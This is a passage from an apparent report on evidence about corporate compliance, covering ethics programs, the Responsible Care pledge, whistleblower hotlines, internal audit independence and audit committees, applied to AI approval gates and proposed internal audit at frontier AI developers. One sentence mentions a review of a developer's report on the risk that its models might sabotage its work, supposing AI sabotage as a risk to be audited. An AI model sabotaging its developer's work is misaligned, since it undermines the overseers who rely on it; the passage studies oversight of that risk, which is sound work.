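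The result casts doubt on giving companies credit for having a program, but it is weak evidence against programs in general. Ethics codes mostly cover topics such as bribery and conflicts of interest, so an employee can follow the code while a machine lacks its safety guard. Inspectors also record violations only at the sites they visit, and some companies may have strengthened their programs because of earlier violations.

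In *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran asked why some companies build ethics into daily work while others keep it separate. An integrated ethics program might, for example, include how a manager met her targets in her performance review. A code that employees sign and file is easy to keep separate from daily work. Using survey answers and archival records, Weaver and colleagues found that outside pressure encouraged easily separated programs, while commitment among top managers could encourage both kinds.

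Their companion survey of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, found that the cheaper kind was common. According to Newswise's *How serious is big business about ethics*, 254 companies responded, and most of those with formal programs were only "going through the motions." *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* concluded that the vast majority had committed themselves to the lower-cost and possibly more symbolic side of ethics work. The survey may understate the problem, because about three-quarters of the Fortune 1000 did not take part and companies proud of their programs were probably more willing to answer.

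A third article from the same group, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), separates how much a program covers from how it tries to influence employees. A program's scope depended more on outside conditions, while its approach to control depended more on managers' commitment. Customers and regulators may therefore be able to push a company to expand its program without changing how its managers use it.

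Since 1991 Australia's competition regulator has encouraged, and sometimes forced, companies to adopt compliance programs. Parker and Nielsen, in *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems* (2006), surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses to see how far they had adopted such programs. In a 2009 article based on the survey, they concluded that formal systems made some difference to how companies managed compliance, but that managers' values, their oversight and the resources available mattered at least as much. The survey's main weakness is that each company described both its system and its conduct. A respondent who thinks well of the company is likely to give favorable answers to both sets of questions, and a secret price-fixing agreement would not appear in the answers.

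### The Responsible Care pledge

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program resembles the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House, because its members promised to behave better but faced no penalties if they didn't. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, ratified it in October 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and over the 1980s the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of the industry rose from 40% to 58%. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one company also hurt more careful companies.

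*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the Responsible Care pledge that members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association signed. The pledge had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified activities but not results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without saying how large, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year in a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check these reports, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another.

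To see whether the pledge reduced pollution, King and Lenox used a federal database in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In any year after the pledge began, 130 to 160 of these companies belonged to the association.

Adding up pounds of chemicals would have treated arsenic like rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger. The weight is 1 divided by the size of an accidental spill, in pounds, that triggers emergency rules. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A factory that releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore scores

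10 × 1 + 5,000 ÷ 5,000 = 11.

They then compared each factory's score with the score they would expect for a factory of its size and type.

Companies that were large, well known and focused on chemicals were more likely to belong to the industry's pledge program, presumably because they had the most to lose if the industry's reputation suffered. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to belong. Membership offered them some protection, since they could point to the pledge after an accident as proof of good intentions.

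After the pledge, members' factories reduced their emissions more slowly than similar factories owned by non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. Before the pledge, the two groups had reduced their emissions at roughly the same rate. From 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about two points among members.

The pledge's apparent harm was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That method relies only on companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that the pledge did harm, but are more confident that it did not speed up members' progress.

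The comparison could still miss a benefit of the pledge. The industry's total emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox suggest that the pledge may have led non-members to clean up by turning the attention of critics and officials toward them.

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three dangers for such pledges. Poor performers may join to hide their poor performance, members may make less effort once the pledge protects them, and some companies may enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. An industry is more likely to avoid these problems if someone can punish members. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators formed to inspect one another. Twice, the institute passed its assessment to the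 federal regulator, which carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that Responsible Care had since replaced its old codes with a modern management system and that members now had a mandatory security program with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King looks back on the research and says that a federal report credited it with a direct role in improving the program. He adds that successful programs tend to have outside pressure on members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules.

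### Surveillance and threats

Some companies keep their promises to police themselves, and a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) policy provides a way to study which ones. The agency offers lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations and take steps to prevent more. A company that accepts this offer makes a promise about its future conduct, and other official records show what it did next.

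Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied industrial facilities covered by the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They found that facilities were more likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

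Threats and surveillance both involve a regulator with the power to punish, but their effects may differ because a threat changes who commits to self-policing. If an official warns a factory that it will be in trouble unless it commits, a manager with no plan to change can commit just to avoid the trouble. A factory that commits without a warning is more likely to have a manager who wants the program. Surveillance continues after the commitment, so a manager who has done nothing may be caught. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on companies' own sense of duty but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

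Regulators choose which facilities to watch and threaten, so the closely watched facilities were not a random group. This could bias the result in either direction. Inspectors may concentrate on the worst polluters, which have the most room to improve. But frequent inspections should also uncover more violations, which would make closely watched facilities look worse.

Short and Toffel's results probably differ from those of Weaver and colleagues because the two studies examined different kinds of outside pressure. Weaver and colleagues found that the pressure they studied encouraged programs that companies can easily keep separate from their work. A company can satisfy an investor who asks whether it has an ethics code by writing one, but that would not satisfy an inspector who measures its chimney emissions. This fits Meyer and Rowan's prediction that decoupling becomes harder when outsiders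 can inspect the work.

Larger penalties may not have the same effect as closer inspection. *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, an Australian study done just before the country raised its cartel penalties, tested how companies' perceived costs and gains affected their compliance. It casts doubt on larger penalties as a solution by themselves, as does the earlier arithmetic about broken AI pledges.

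### Putting someone in charge

Most compliance programs combine several measures, so a company that improves can't easily tell which one helped. In a 2006 study of diversity programs at 708 private US workplaces, the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly estimated the effect of each measure separately. They matched federal data on who held management jobs from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each employer had adopted each practice. They could then see whether the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management rose after an employer introduced a practice such as a training course.

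Making someone responsible for diversity, such as a committee or a full-time manager, led to the broadest gains. Training courses and performance reviews meant to reduce managers' bias were the least effective, and mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. Training and mentoring worked better at employers that had put someone in charge. A responsible person can check whether departments use a new practice as intended, and managers from different departments who sit on a committee can take its proposals back to their teams.

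Following the same workplaces for three decades rules out many explanations, such as certain employers always having had more women managers. A new chief executive who both appointed a diversity manager and promoted more women could still explain the gains. Employers also had to remember when they had introduced practices, sometimes many years earlier. The federal data count all managers together, so the gains may have been confined to the lowest ranks.

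Later research by Dobbin and other colleagues complicates the lesson for approval gates. Rules that limited managers' discretion, such as mandatory job tests for applicants, tended to reduce diversity in management, apparently because managers resented them and worked around them. Rules that made vacancies and promotion paths visible did better. Oversight by diversity managers and federal officials improved the effects of such reforms. An AI approval gate also limits a product manager's discretion, so it may provoke similar resistance. A gate built into the release software is harder to work around than a hiring test, but a resentful team may still try to avoid triggering it.

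### Testing hotlines by using them

Most studies of compliance programs rely on what companies report about themselves. In the most direct test of whether companies do what they promise, Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes contacted the anonymous hotlines that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires of listed companies and checked whether they worked. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports the results, and an earlier version, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), gives more detail about the method.

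Soltes randomly selected 250 of 685 large and mid-sized US companies and tried the phone numbers and web addresses of their hotlines, which he usually found in their codes of conduct. At one-fifth of the companies, he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to an error page. One company's mailbox for anonymous reports rejected messages not sent from an employee's company account. At another company, the woman who answered thought he had the wrong number. She later used caller ID to call him back and offered to record his report, which was meant to be anonymous.

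He then sent each company four questions over two months, in random order and always in the same words:

- Could the company let a city council member use its parking lot for his child's school, although he might later vote on the company's zoning?
- Was it acceptable to hold back invoices?
- Did a colleague photographed at a neo-Nazi rally violate company policy?
- What should an employee who avoids alcohol for religious reasons do if the manager gives a client's account to colleagues who drink?

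About 90% of companies replied to Soltes within two weeks, which contradicts the common suspicion that employers set up hotlines only for legal protection and ignore the calls. Companies replied about as readily to questions about harassment and discrimination as to questions about money, although Sarbanes-Oxley covers only accounting concerns.

The quality of the answers varied more. Most companies asked for details before advising on the parking lot, but 46 immediately answered yes or no, in almost equal numbers. One praised the idea as good for the community, while another replied that its anti-bribery policy prohibited it. On the invoices, one company warned of financial fraud, and another called the practice ordinary cash flow management.

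The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes how senior executives at the chemical company Chemours delayed payments to suppliers to meet cash-flow targets that helped determine their bonuses. A hotline tip led to the departure of the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and to investigations by the SEC and the Department of Justice. The company said its own review found no material misstatement of its accounts.

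Soltes estimated the strength of companies' accounting controls and found that obstacles to using hotlines were more common at companies with stronger predicted controls. He suggests that companies may set up a working hotline and then fail to maintain it, whereas theories of cosmetic compliance describe deliberate deception. Outside contractors run more than 90% of the telephone lines, external auditors do not normally check them, and regulators had not tested them. A broken link can therefore stay broken for years without anyone intending it.

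In the same study, the codes of 13% of companies discouraged anonymous reports, for example by urging callers to give their names. Companies with weaker predicted controls, and those with more recent regulatory violations, were more likely to do this.

Soltes measured whether hotlines worked, not what they achieved, so he did not have to account for differences between companies with and without them. His test was limited to large companies, which can more easily afford compliance staff. He asked about situations that might become misconduct rather than accusing a senior executive, which would have been a harder test. He also ended each exchange after the first question, so he couldn't see whether anyone would have investigated. A company may answer a call without acting on it. Soltes cites a forensic audit manager at the security company ADT, who found that the company had received at least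 seven calls about one theft over two years. ADT lost more than $100,000, and the manager thought that investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

Studying what happens after a hotline call requires access to companies' records. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) obtained nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies through a hotline provider. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. A large number of reports may therefore be a good sign, because employees call when they expect someone to listen. But Stubben and Welch could not assign hotlines at random, and companies that listen to employees probably differ in other ways that could explain the result.

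### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Comparison | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| McKendall and colleagues | Companies with stronger and weaker ethics programs | Violations may have prompted the programs |
| Weaver and colleagues | Companies under different outside pressures, with more and less committed managers | Executives described their own companies, and most did not respond |
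| Parker and Nielsen | Australian businesses with more and less complete systems | The same company reported on its system and its conduct |
| King and Lenox | Members and non-members, before and after the pledge | Few companies joined or left, and the pledge may have affected non-members |
| Short and Toffel | Facilities under different levels of surveillance and threat | Regulators chose whom to watch and threaten |
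| Kalev and colleagues | The same workplaces before and after each practice | Other changes may have come at the same time |
| Soltes | Companies' responses to identical questions | An answer is not an investigation |

The evidence for giving a control a named owner is fairly consistent. Besides the diversity study, Soltes estimated that companies had an 18% probability of treating the invoice question as serious when an identified person signed the reply, compared with 4% otherwise. Signing may make the writer more careful, but companies that take complaints seriously may also be more likely to let staff sign. At Siemens, by contrast, managers could remove their signatures from payment approvals.

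Evidence from pollution control and hiring supports outside surveillance. In hiring, some practices worked better at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules. Follow-up has the weakest statistical support because companies rarely let researchers see what they do with complaints. The ADT case shows why follow-up matters, but the manager's estimate of the avoidable loss is one person's judgment.

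Researchers disagree about how much compliance programs depend on senior managers. Weaver and colleagues, and Parker and Nielsen, give considerable weight to those managers' commitment, while Kalev and colleagues found gains from particular structures. The difference may partly reflect their methods, since researchers who ask executives about commitment are likely to find that it matters. The two accounts are compatible, because committed managers create posts and committees that can keep working after the managers leave.

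These studies give mixed support to the claim that stated commitments rarely become enforced controls. Most large companies in the 1990s chose the inexpensive parts of ethics programs, and Responsible Care members did no better than their competitors. Yet four-fifths of the companies that Soltes contacted had hotlines with no obvious obstacles, and nine in ten answered his questions. A hotline costs little, the law requires one, and a contractor can run it. It also doesn't delay a product launch, as an AI approval gate may, so companies have less reason to weaken it.

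The studies that link AI governance to results are still surveys, such as those by EY and Oxford Economics and by Smith and colleagues, in which the same people described both the controls and the results. A company could get better evidence by copying Soltes's method. Someone outside the project could submit models that should fail, without telling the reviewers, and count how many the gate stops. A gate that lets through one bad model in five would have about a 4% chance (0.8^14) of stopping 14 planted models in a row. A gate that stopped all 14 would therefore probably have a failure rate below one in five, at least for the kinds of fault in the planted models.

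## Studies of internal audit independence

WorldCom's internal auditors exposed the finance chief's fraud although their department reported to him in most respects. One example can't show whether that reporting line usually matters, so accounting researchers have compared hundreds of companies whose audit departments differ in how much management controls them. They have also run experiments in which auditors judge the same case under different arrangements. The results matter for AI governance because, in the three lines model, internal audit is responsible for checking that an approval gate still works.

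### What managers can do to their auditors

Independence depends on what managers can do to an auditor who displeases them. Suppose the imaginary lender's head of audit compares the list of live models with the approval log and finds four that nobody approved. If the chief executive hired her, sets her bonus and can dismiss her, she has a reason to describe the four as a paperwork problem. She has less reason if the audit committee makes those decisions and receives her report before management can edit it. If she hopes to run the lending business later, she also may not want to embarrass the people who run it now.

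An organization chart shows little about how independent internal audit is. Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, cite earlier research in which 96% of chief internal auditors agreed that internal audit reports to the audit committee. Because this reporting line is so common, it can't distinguish strong departments from weak ones. Abbott and colleagues suspected that the formal line could be "ceremonial", so they measured how much influence the committee had over several aspects of internal audit compared with management.

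Managers can also interfere directly. FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015) reports on a survey of 494 North American heads of audit by the research foundation of the Institute of Internal Auditors. More than half had been ordered at least once to omit or change an important finding, and 49% had been ordered to stay out of high-risk areas. Some faced threats of dismissal, and others budget cuts. As with the executives who admitted bypassing AI governance, "at least once" may mean one incident in a long career. An order to stay out of an area is especially damaging because auditors never produce a finding that someone could discover later.

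Pay can influence internal auditors even when no one gives them an order. In a 2003 experiment by the accounting researcher Arnold Schneider, more internal auditors chose not to report a breach of accounting rules when their bonus depended on the share price than when their pay was fixed. Owning shares had no such effect.

Many companies also use internal audit to train future managers, who spend a few years there before moving into the business. They learn how the whole company works, and the prospect of promotion attracts good recruits, but they audit their future colleagues and bosses. Most Fortune 500 companies rotate auditors this way, according to an industry report cited in *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015).

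### What company records show

Outside banking, US regulators do not enforce the quality of internal audit or require companies to disclose it. Researchers have therefore relied on private surveys of audit departments, linking the responses to the companies' published accounts and legal records.

Prawitt, Smith and Wood (2009), in *Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management*, examined whether companies with better internal audit departments manipulate their profits less. They scored each department on six characteristics from the standard outside auditors use to assess internal audit teams. One of their two signs of manipulation was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. If a company reports a profit of $50 million and takes in $30 million in cash, its accruals are $20 million. If $12 million is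 normal for similar companies, the other $8 million is abnormal. Managers may have recorded sales early to raise that year's profit, or the company may have made many sales in December that customers hadn't yet paid for.

They also used how often a company exactly met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts as a sign of manipulation. On both measures, companies with higher-quality internal audit showed less manipulation. Abbott and colleagues considered the same evidence mixed, and thought this might be because the characteristics were added into one score.

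A 2011 article by Lin and colleagues linked internal audit at 214 companies to the material weaknesses they disclosed under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies disclosed fewer weaknesses when their internal auditors had more education, checked the quality of their own fieldwork, audited activities related to financial reporting, and followed up on problems found earlier. Because these auditors were apparently looking harder, the low counts more likely reflect sound controls than missed weaknesses. The follow-up result also fits JPMorgan's experience, where nobody made sure that the trading office repaired its model.

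The clearest estimate of an effect comes from Ege (2013), *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, which summarizes a dissertation covering 617 US companies from 2000 to 2009. Ege counted a company as having misconduct if regulators had brought an enforcement action over fraud, bribery or other intentional wrongdoing, or if the company had settled a shareholder class action. The chance of misconduct in any year was 9.9%. For a company whose audit department was one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six, if quality follows a bell curve), the chance was about 2.3 percentage points lower, or roughly 7.6%.

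The result held after Ege (2015) adjusted for the quality of the board, the audit committee, the outside auditor and internal controls. However, the study covers only misconduct that became public. A strong audit department might bring more wrongdoing to light, in which case the estimate understates the deterrent effect. It might also help a company deal with wrongdoing before regulators hear of it, in which case the estimate overstates the effect.

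Ege also looked at what companies did after their misconduct was exposed. Their audit departments had been weaker than those of similar companies during the misconduct. Afterwards they hired more experienced and better certified auditors, but they did not increase the auditors' independence any more than the comparison companies did. Their boards may have concluded that the problem was a lack of skill. But new certificates are also easier to show a regulator than a change in who can fire the head of audit, which matters to a company repairing its reputation.

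Christ and colleagues tested the effect of rotating internal auditors into management. They interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairmen, then compared companies' accounts. Companies that rotated staff through internal audit had significantly lower financial reporting quality. The gap was smaller where the department kept the same leaders, or where the audit committee or management supervised it closely. Rotation probably reduces skill as well as independence, since an auditor who leaves after two years never becomes very experienced. The comparison therefore can't show which of the two losses lowered reporting quality.

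### Why auditors need both skill and independence

Abbott and colleagues argued that independence can't make up for a lack of competence, nor competence for a lack of independence. An auditor has to be able to find a misstatement and be willing to report it.

| Company | Chance that auditors find it | Chance that they report it if they do | Average of the two | Chance that the audit committee hears of it |
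|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 50% | 16% |

A score that averages skill and independence ranks the companies equally, although company B's committee is about one and a half times as likely to hear of the problem. Independence also matters more when auditors are skilled. Raising the chance that auditors report what they find from 20% to 60% would make the committee 32 percentage points more likely to hear of a misstatement if the auditors find 80% of them, but only 8 points more likely if they find 20%.

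Abbott and colleagues tested this idea with survey answers from the heads of audit at 189 Fortune 1000 companies for 2009. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit budget, presumably because better auditors cost more. Their results supported the hypothesis that internal audit monitors the accounts effectively only when it is both competent and independent. Hourly cost is a rough measure of competence, since a company in New York pays more for the same skill. Heads of audit may also overstate how much their committees control.

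Ege got a different result. He found that companies with more competent auditors had less misconduct, but that independence made no detectable difference.

The disagreement may come from how the researchers measured independence. Ege's measure included the reporting relationship with the audit committee, which nearly all large US companies claim to have. A measure that barely varies will show little effect even if real independence matters a great deal. Abbott and colleagues asked a better question, who had influence in practice, but their data come from a single year.

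None of these studies randomly assigned audit departments to companies. A chief executive with nothing to hide has less reason to resist a strong, well-paid audit team, so honest management could explain part of every result.

### Why reporting to the board did not make auditors franker

Experiments avoid that problem because the researchers decide which auditors report to whom. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to assess the risk of fraud. The researchers varied how high the risk was and whether the assessment would go to management or to the audit committee.

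The auditors felt more personal threat when reporting a high risk to the audit committee than to management, so they gave the committee lower risk ratings. Rules that send auditors' reports to the committee assume instead that auditors will speak more freely there.

Internal auditors are probably reluctant to give an audit committee a high fraud-risk rating because the rating is an opinion about something that may not have happened. A manager who receives a high rating can look into it quietly. The committee's outside directors may order an investigation, and the auditor then has to defend her opinion to people who have a say over her job, while working every day with the managers she bypassed. If the investigation finds nothing, she has upset both groups. Norman and colleagues conclude that the committee itself can threaten auditors' independence.

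They also tested whether splitting fraud risk into parts and rating each separately helped. The method did not affect internal auditors as it had outside auditors, and it did not bring the expected benefits.

Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 internal auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a large investment. When the company used internal audit as a training ground for managers, auditors who reported to senior management rated the risks closer to what management wanted. Otherwise, the risk ratings were about the same whoever received them. Unexpectedly, auditors also recommended the investment more strongly to the committee than to management.

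An earlier experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman (2013) varied how much control the board had over auditors' promotion into senior management. Auditors were less objective when they expected such a promotion, and even less so when the board had more control over it. Together, the experiments suggest that auditors adjust their judgments to suit whoever controls their careers, including independent directors. The participants judged written cases with no job at stake, so in a real company the pressure may be stronger, or professional duty may count for more.

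These results don't justify sending reports to management instead. A frank warning does little good if the person who reads it is committing the fraud, as would have been the case at WorldCom. A better response is to have auditors report findings that are harder to soften. At the lender, they could replace a judgment that an anxious auditor might soften, such as "the risk of unapproved releases is moderate," with a count that the committee can check, such as "four of 31 live models have no approval number."

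### The proposal for frontier developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set up internal audit departments, which banks and most listed companies already have. Schuett argues that boards depend on executives for information. Outside directors work part-time, and managers may tell them what they want to hear. In an ordinary large company, a chief risk officer tells the board how big the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how reliable those reports are.

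Schuett suggests that auditors at an AI developer could look for untested capabilities and question whether laboratory results predict what a model does in customers' hands. They could sit in when staff discuss test results, because people who built a model and want to release it may play down bad results. They could also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework in practice or only on paper. Employees could bring concerns to the auditors, who work outside the management chain but inside the company, so that sensitive information need not leak. Schuett acknowledges that this isn't a typical job for internal audit.

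Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in November 2023, whose members reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them. He says nobody can tell what an audit department would have changed, but it might have given the directors documents to cite when employees and investors demanded reasons for Altman's dismissal.

Schuett found, from public information up to 2024, that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence in December 2025 that anyone was providing assurance over developers' governance or their compliance with their own frameworks. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models and safeguards, and security certificates covered a few other areas. Both findings depend on what companies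 disclose. For instance, outsiders may not know whether auditors at Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, ever look at a model release.

Stock market rules may push some developers to set up internal audit. Abbott and colleagues note that the New York Stock Exchange has required listed companies to have it since 2006. Nasdaq proposed the same rule in 2013 but shelved it after companies objected to the cost. Whether a developer listing in New York needs an audit department could therefore depend on which exchange it picks. A required department could still spend all its time on the accounts and never check the developer's AI commitments.

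### Objections to the proposal

Internal audits slow companies down. Schuett notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and that auditors who found a flaw in its risk assessments could have added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's interest, and cites the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak support for safety audits because investors were reacting to a visible embarrassment, while the harms that auditors are most needed to catch may appear years later or fall on people who own no shares.

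Managers may also capture the auditors, and the survey of 494 heads of audit suggests that this risk is real. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors, red teams and ethics boards to reduce it.

Schuett also suggests that the first developer to create an internal audit function would get most of the publicity and might seem more legitimate. That is a practical argument for persuading a company. But under Meyer and Rowan's theory, a company that sets up an audit department to look responsible gets that benefit as soon as it announces the department, and gains nothing more by letting the auditors find problems.

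The hardest problem is expertise. Few people know both auditing and AI, so Schuett recommends that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Research by Abbott and colleagues shows why auditors need both competence and independence. An experienced bank auditor who can't tell a sound evaluation from a poor one lacks competence, like the auditors at company C. A safety researcher who moves to audit for a year and then returns to a product team may lack independence, like those at company A. Gomez and colleagues mention a cooling-off period, so that former safety staff don't audit controls they recently helped to design.

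Schuett notes that audit methods for frontier AI don't exist, largely because the field has no settled practices to base them on, and that new methods could quickly go out of date. Auditors could still measure a company against its own written promises, which needs no industry standard, but this works less well when the promises are vague. An auditor can establish whether a company tested a model before release, but will struggle to establish whether it "sufficiently" reduced a risk, as OpenAI's framework requires, if nobody has defined the word.

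### Checking the gate without judging the model

Gomez and colleagues show that much of the work doesn't require rare skills. They divide it into three levels.

| What auditors examine | Examples | Skill needed | How quickly findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Dangerous capabilities, whether refusals and filters hold | Scarce AI safety expertise | Quickly, as attackers find new tricks |
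| The surrounding systems | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Ordinary IT and security auditing | More slowly |
| Governance | Release gates, board oversight, overrides | Ordinary governance auditing | Slowest |

An auditor with no training in machine learning could check four of the five tests of a binding gate, and part of the fifth, which concerns evidence. The auditor could use the dates on documents to see whether the pass mark was set before the results came in, but a specialist would need to judge whether the pass mark measures the right thing.

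Governance audits can fail when nobody examines the technology. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, yet staff left a known software flaw unpatched and attackers exploited it. Gomez and colleagues therefore favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular questions. A fully outsourced department may look more independent, but its provider may hope to sell the company other services, and the company would have to share its most sensitive information with outsiders.

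When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that the company's models might sabotage its work, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the reviewers have to trust its answers.

Audit schedules also lag behind model releases. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so three models could come out between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half of that gap. Quarterly audits of everything would exhaust the safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. The least burdensome way to check an approval gate is to use software that compares the list of running models with the approval log every day and alerts the auditors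 to any mismatch, though the software itself must also be audited.

Auditors normally have a right to see everything, but a developer has good reason not to give them copies of the model weights, whose theft could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors, and say that auditors who still can't see enough should state that they offer only limited assurance. The risk of theft is a poor excuse for withholding the approval log, which contains names, dates and reasons and can't be used to run a model.

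## Studies of boards and of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

An audit committee that receives a list of unapproved models still has to act on it. Outsiders can't watch most boards at work, so researchers have compared the accounts of companies whose directors differ in independence, expertise and access to information. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave them better evidence because, within a few years, it made many companies change their audit committees and report on their controls. These studies concern accounting, but they come close to measuring what a board or a law adds to a company's own promises.

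### Independent directors and the accounts

Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, found that abnormal accruals, a sign of manipulated profits, were smaller at companies with more independent boards or audit committees. They rose sharply when a board or committee lost independence.

An earlier draft, *Audit Committee, Board of Director Characteristics, and Earnings Management* (Klein, 2000), explains the measure. For each industry, Klein estimated how accruals normally move with sales and equipment. With the draft's average figures, and without a tiny constant, the formula is

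expected accruals = 0.03 × growth in sales − 0.08 × cost of plant and equipment.

Sales growth raises accruals because customers owe more money at the end of the year. Equipment lowers them because it loses value, which reduces profit without using cash. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets has $500 million of equipment, and its sales grow by $200 million. Its expected accruals are $6 million from sales growth minus $40 million for equipment, or −$34 million. If its actual accruals are −$10 million, the $24 million difference is abnormal, or 2.4% of its assets. Klein counted abnormal accruals in both directions, since managers may also want to understate profits, for example before they buy the company themselves.

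The draft covers 687 large US companies in the early 1990s. After adjustments for size, debt and other differences, abnormal accruals were about a third smaller at companies whose audit committees had a majority of independent directors. Companies with entirely independent committees did no better than the rest. In this version, the independence of the board as a whole made no reliable difference, so the evidence is firmer for audit committees than for boards.

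In December 1999 the SEC approved stock exchange rules that required large listed companies to have audit committees of at least three directors, all independent. Congress later included full independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Kim and Klein (2017), in *Did the 1999 NYSE and NASDAQ Listing Standard Changes ...*, tested the 1999 rule on 1,122 companies by looking for unusual share price movements on days when the rule came closer to approval. Shares of companies that would have to change their committees did not rise compared with the others, though they should have if investors expected the rule to help.

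Kim and Klein also compared how the quality of accounts changed at companies that had to change their committees and at companies that already complied, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose abnormal accruals fall from 5% to 4% of assets in the first group and from 4% to 3% in the second. Both groups improve by one point, so something other than the rule probably caused the improvement. Kim and Klein found no sign that the rule improved reporting. The result was the same without the roughly 2% of companies, including Apple and Costco, that used an exception to keep a director who was not independent.

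The rule may have come too late to show an effect. Klein's draft suggests that the benefit comes from having an independent majority, and 87% of the companies in the draft already had one in the early 1990s.

### Expertise

*Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) compared 159 US companies that had to correct their published earnings in 2000 or 2001 with 159 others of similar size in the same industries. The independence of the board and the audit committee made no difference, but the chance of a correction was much lower when at least one independent director had a background in accounting or finance.

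According to Agrawal and Chadha's 2003 draft, 18% of the companies that corrected their earnings had a financial expert on the board, compared with 44% of the others. The odds ratio is (0.18 ÷ 0.82) ÷ (0.44 ÷ 0.56), or about 0.28. Since few companies have to correct their earnings, this implies that a company with a financial expert was a little over a quarter as likely to do so as one without, before adjusting for anything else.

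Independent directors made up 94% of the average audit committee in both groups, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect of independence, though expertise varied much more. Ege's study of internal audit also had little chance of detecting some effects, for a similar reason.

Better-run companies might also be more likely to recruit financial experts, in which case the experts would get credit for managers' honesty. Agrawal and Chadha checked whether companies with experts had been more profitable beforehand and found almost no connection. This is only partly reassuring, because profitability is a poor measure of honesty, as Enron's reported profits showed. Agrawal and Chadha also think an expert is unlikely to help a company hide its errors, since an outside director would risk lawsuits and her reputation for little gain.

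According to the draft, independence alone may achieve little because audit committees at the time usually met only two or three times a year, which gave outside directors little chance of finding fraud in a large company. A director who can read the accounts will at least make better use of those meetings.

### The cost of information

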